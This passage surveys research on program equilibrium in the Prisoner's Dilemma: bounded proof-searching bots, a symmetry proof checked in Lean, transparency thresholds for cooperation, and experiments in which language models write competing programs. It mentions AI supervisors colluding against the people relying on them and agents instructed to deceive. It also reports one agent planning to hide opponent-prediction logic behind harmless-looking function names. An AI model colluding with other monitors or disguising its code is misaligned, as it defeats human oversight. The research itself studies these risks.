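If CupodBot can only search proofs of up to 10 characters, it can't find a proof that an unconditional defector defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

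Perhaps surprisingly, two CupodBots both defect for large *k* and earn 1 each. CupodBot defects against itself if there is a short enough proof that it does, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The same argument shows that two bounded FairBots cooperate.

Critch and colleagues left open what DupocBot and CupodBot do when they play each other. Duclaux and colleagues answered this with a symmetry argument. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot's code. The proof system also treats the two moves symmetrically. It consists of PA with two extra symbols, one for each move, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which.

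1. Exchange the two symbols everywhere in a valid proof. Every step remains valid and the length stays the same.
2. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects against it. The exchange turns each of these statements into the other.
3. So if either search succeeds, the other does too.
4. If both succeed, DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. But DupocBot would then have proved that CupodBot cooperates, which is false. The proof system proves only truths, so this can't happen.
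5. Both searches therefore fail. DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates, and they earn 5 and 0.

This result holds for every *k*, unlike results that rely on Löb's theorem. Step 2 requires a special way of naming programs, because a proof normally refers to a program by a code number, and exchanging the two symbols would leave that number unchanged. The paper gives each program a name that contains the symbols, so exchanging them turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's. Critch and colleagues had asked the question about a broader class of proof systems, and the answer covers only the one used here.

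For large *k*, the programs earn the following with the standard payoffs.

| Earnings of | against an unconditional cooperator | against an unconditional defector (CDT) | against DupocBot | against CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional defector (CDT)** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **DupocBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **CupodBot** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both the CDT program and DupocBot defect against CupodBot, but DupocBot earns 4 more than the CDT program. This is because CupodBot defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and it can't prove this about DupocBot. A designer who expected to face CupodBot would therefore want a program whose defection is too hard to prove, whereas one who expected to face DupocBot would want a program whose cooperation is easy to prove.

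Researchers can also get these games wrong. Critch and colleagues described DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They gave an example in which it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but it defects against everyone when *k* is large. A proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the conditional, because it would show that "I cooperate" is false. Such a proof would therefore make DIMCID defect, and by Löb's theorem one exists. It is a spurious proof, like those that cause problems for proof-based UDT.

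### Checking the proofs by computer

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their results in Lean, a language in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove. The work took about two months and produced about 159,000 lines of code, including about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. A reader who trusts Lean and the logic library the work builds on needs to check only ten definitions to know what the results mean.

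About 96,000 of those lines prove an upper limit on the work needed to confirm that a given proof exists. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem depends on such a limit. Critch had expected the work to grow in proportion to the proof's length, but Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker limit, a polynomial of degree 16 in that length. The weaker limit is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length is at most some power of log *k*, and even the sixteenth power of such a length is far below *k* when *k* is large.

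The researchers compared twelve programs and determined the outcome for 69 of the 78 possible pairs, counting each program's game against itself. The other nine depend on an open question about the length of proofs. When no proof of at most *k* characters exists, a program's search for one fails, but proving that none exists may take more than *k* characters.

The question matters for a bounded PrudentBot, which has to prove that its opponent defects against an unconditional defector. If the opponent is DupocBot or another PrudentBot, it defects against the defector because its own proof search fails, and PrudentBot needs a short proof of that failure. The unbounded version uses a stronger theory for this step, which doesn't help when the obstacle is proof length. For large *k*, two bounded PrudentBots earn 3 each if a short enough proof exists and 1 each if it doesn't. The best of the unbounded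 programs may therefore lose its advantage over CDT when it plays a copy of itself.

### When programs know only part of the code

In practice, a program may have only partial information about its opponent, such as how the opponent responded to a few tests or just which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues measured how much a program needs to know for cooperation to survive. They were interested in AI systems that supervise each other, where cooperation would be collusion against the people relying on them.

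They began with full transparency and a set of eight programs, including an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, DupocBot and CupodBot. Mutual cooperation paid 2 each, mutual defection 0, defecting on a cooperator 3, and cooperating with a defector −1. They listed every equilibrium, including those in which designers choose programs at random. Some equilibria give full cooperation, one gives mutual cooperation 11/18 of the time, and some give full defection. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both designers choose DupocBot at least 1/9 of the time.

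They simulated 1,000 populations with random starting mixtures to see which of these outcomes each would reach. Programs that earned more than average became more common. In all 1,000 populations, DupocBot survived, the unconditional defector died out, and the population reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, DupocBot coexisted with unconditional cooperators and a tit-for-tat program, because all three earn the same once the exploiters are gone.

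This result assumes that the short proofs in the open question don't exist. When the simulation assumed they do, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation and the other 41 were still defecting at the end. The share that reached full cooperation also fell slightly from the original result, to 97.5%, when the researchers added two programs that each defect only against a specific opponent, which for one of them is DupocBot.

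In the next experiment, each program saw a probability for each of the eight programs it might face, instead of its opponent's code. It added up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperated if the total reached a threshold, which the researchers called its caution. They measured transparency as the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the probabilities removed, from 0 if they revealed nothing to 1 if they identified the opponent.

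In one version, the information made programs that behaved alike harder to tell apart. At each level of caution, full cooperation became an equilibrium once transparency reached a certain level, and it remained one at every higher level tested.

| Caution | Lowest transparency that allows full cooperation |
|---|---|
| **50%** | 0.14 |
| **60%** | 0.29 |
| **70%** | 0.44 |
| **80%** | 0.48 |
| **90%** | 0.66 |
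| **100%** | 1.00 |

With caution at 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled without settling. In another version, where programs with similar code were harder to tell apart, the threshold was 0.07 at 50% caution and still 1 at 100%.

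These experiments support the view that readable code accounts for much of the cooperation. The eight programs follow fixed rules, and none chooses between moves by comparing payoffs. The populations come to cooperate because successful programs spread, without anyone using an updateless theory. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium at every level of transparency, and the thresholds come from one small set of programs and one simple way of responding to uncertainty.

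### Language models that write the programs

People wrote the programs in all these games, or at least specified what they should do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write them instead. They first tested whether models could understand such code. Each model read 239 existing strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. OpenAI's o4-mini predicted correctly about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) similarly proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program.

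In the main experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi-K2 each wrote a Python program, and the programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs. Each program could read the other's current code and the history of moves. Each agent then saw the results and its opponent's code and wrote a new program, ten times in all. The researchers ran each pairing ten times. They instructed some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to use deception where it helped.

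The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first match. After that, the agents relied more on the history of play and moved towards simple reciprocal strategies like tit for tat. The agents that could deceive did not substantially outperform their opponents. When the researchers used the average scores to model how the three types would spread in a population, both a cooperative population and a deceptive one were stable. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's coins, the plain score-maximisers took over.

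An agent that can read its opponent's full code might still not understand it. In the coin game, one agent planned to write a program that would predict its opponent's next step and to disguise this with harmless-looking function names.

The cooperation rates come from a separate test, in which the researchers instructed pairs of agents based on DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. The two agents could not coordinate. Over ten runs of 20 rounds each, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves would have defected throughout unless the two texts happened to match.

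These experiments don't test UDT against CDT. The researchers told the DeepSeek agents to write similarity-based cooperators and suggested tit for tat as a fallback, so the high rates mainly show that the model could follow these instructions. The Kimi-K2 agents received different goals but not different decision procedures. All the games were also repeated, so an agent that counts only causal effects could cooperate to avoid retaliation in later rounds. To compare the theories, the researchers would have needed one-shot games in which agents with the same goal but different decision procedures faced the same opponents.
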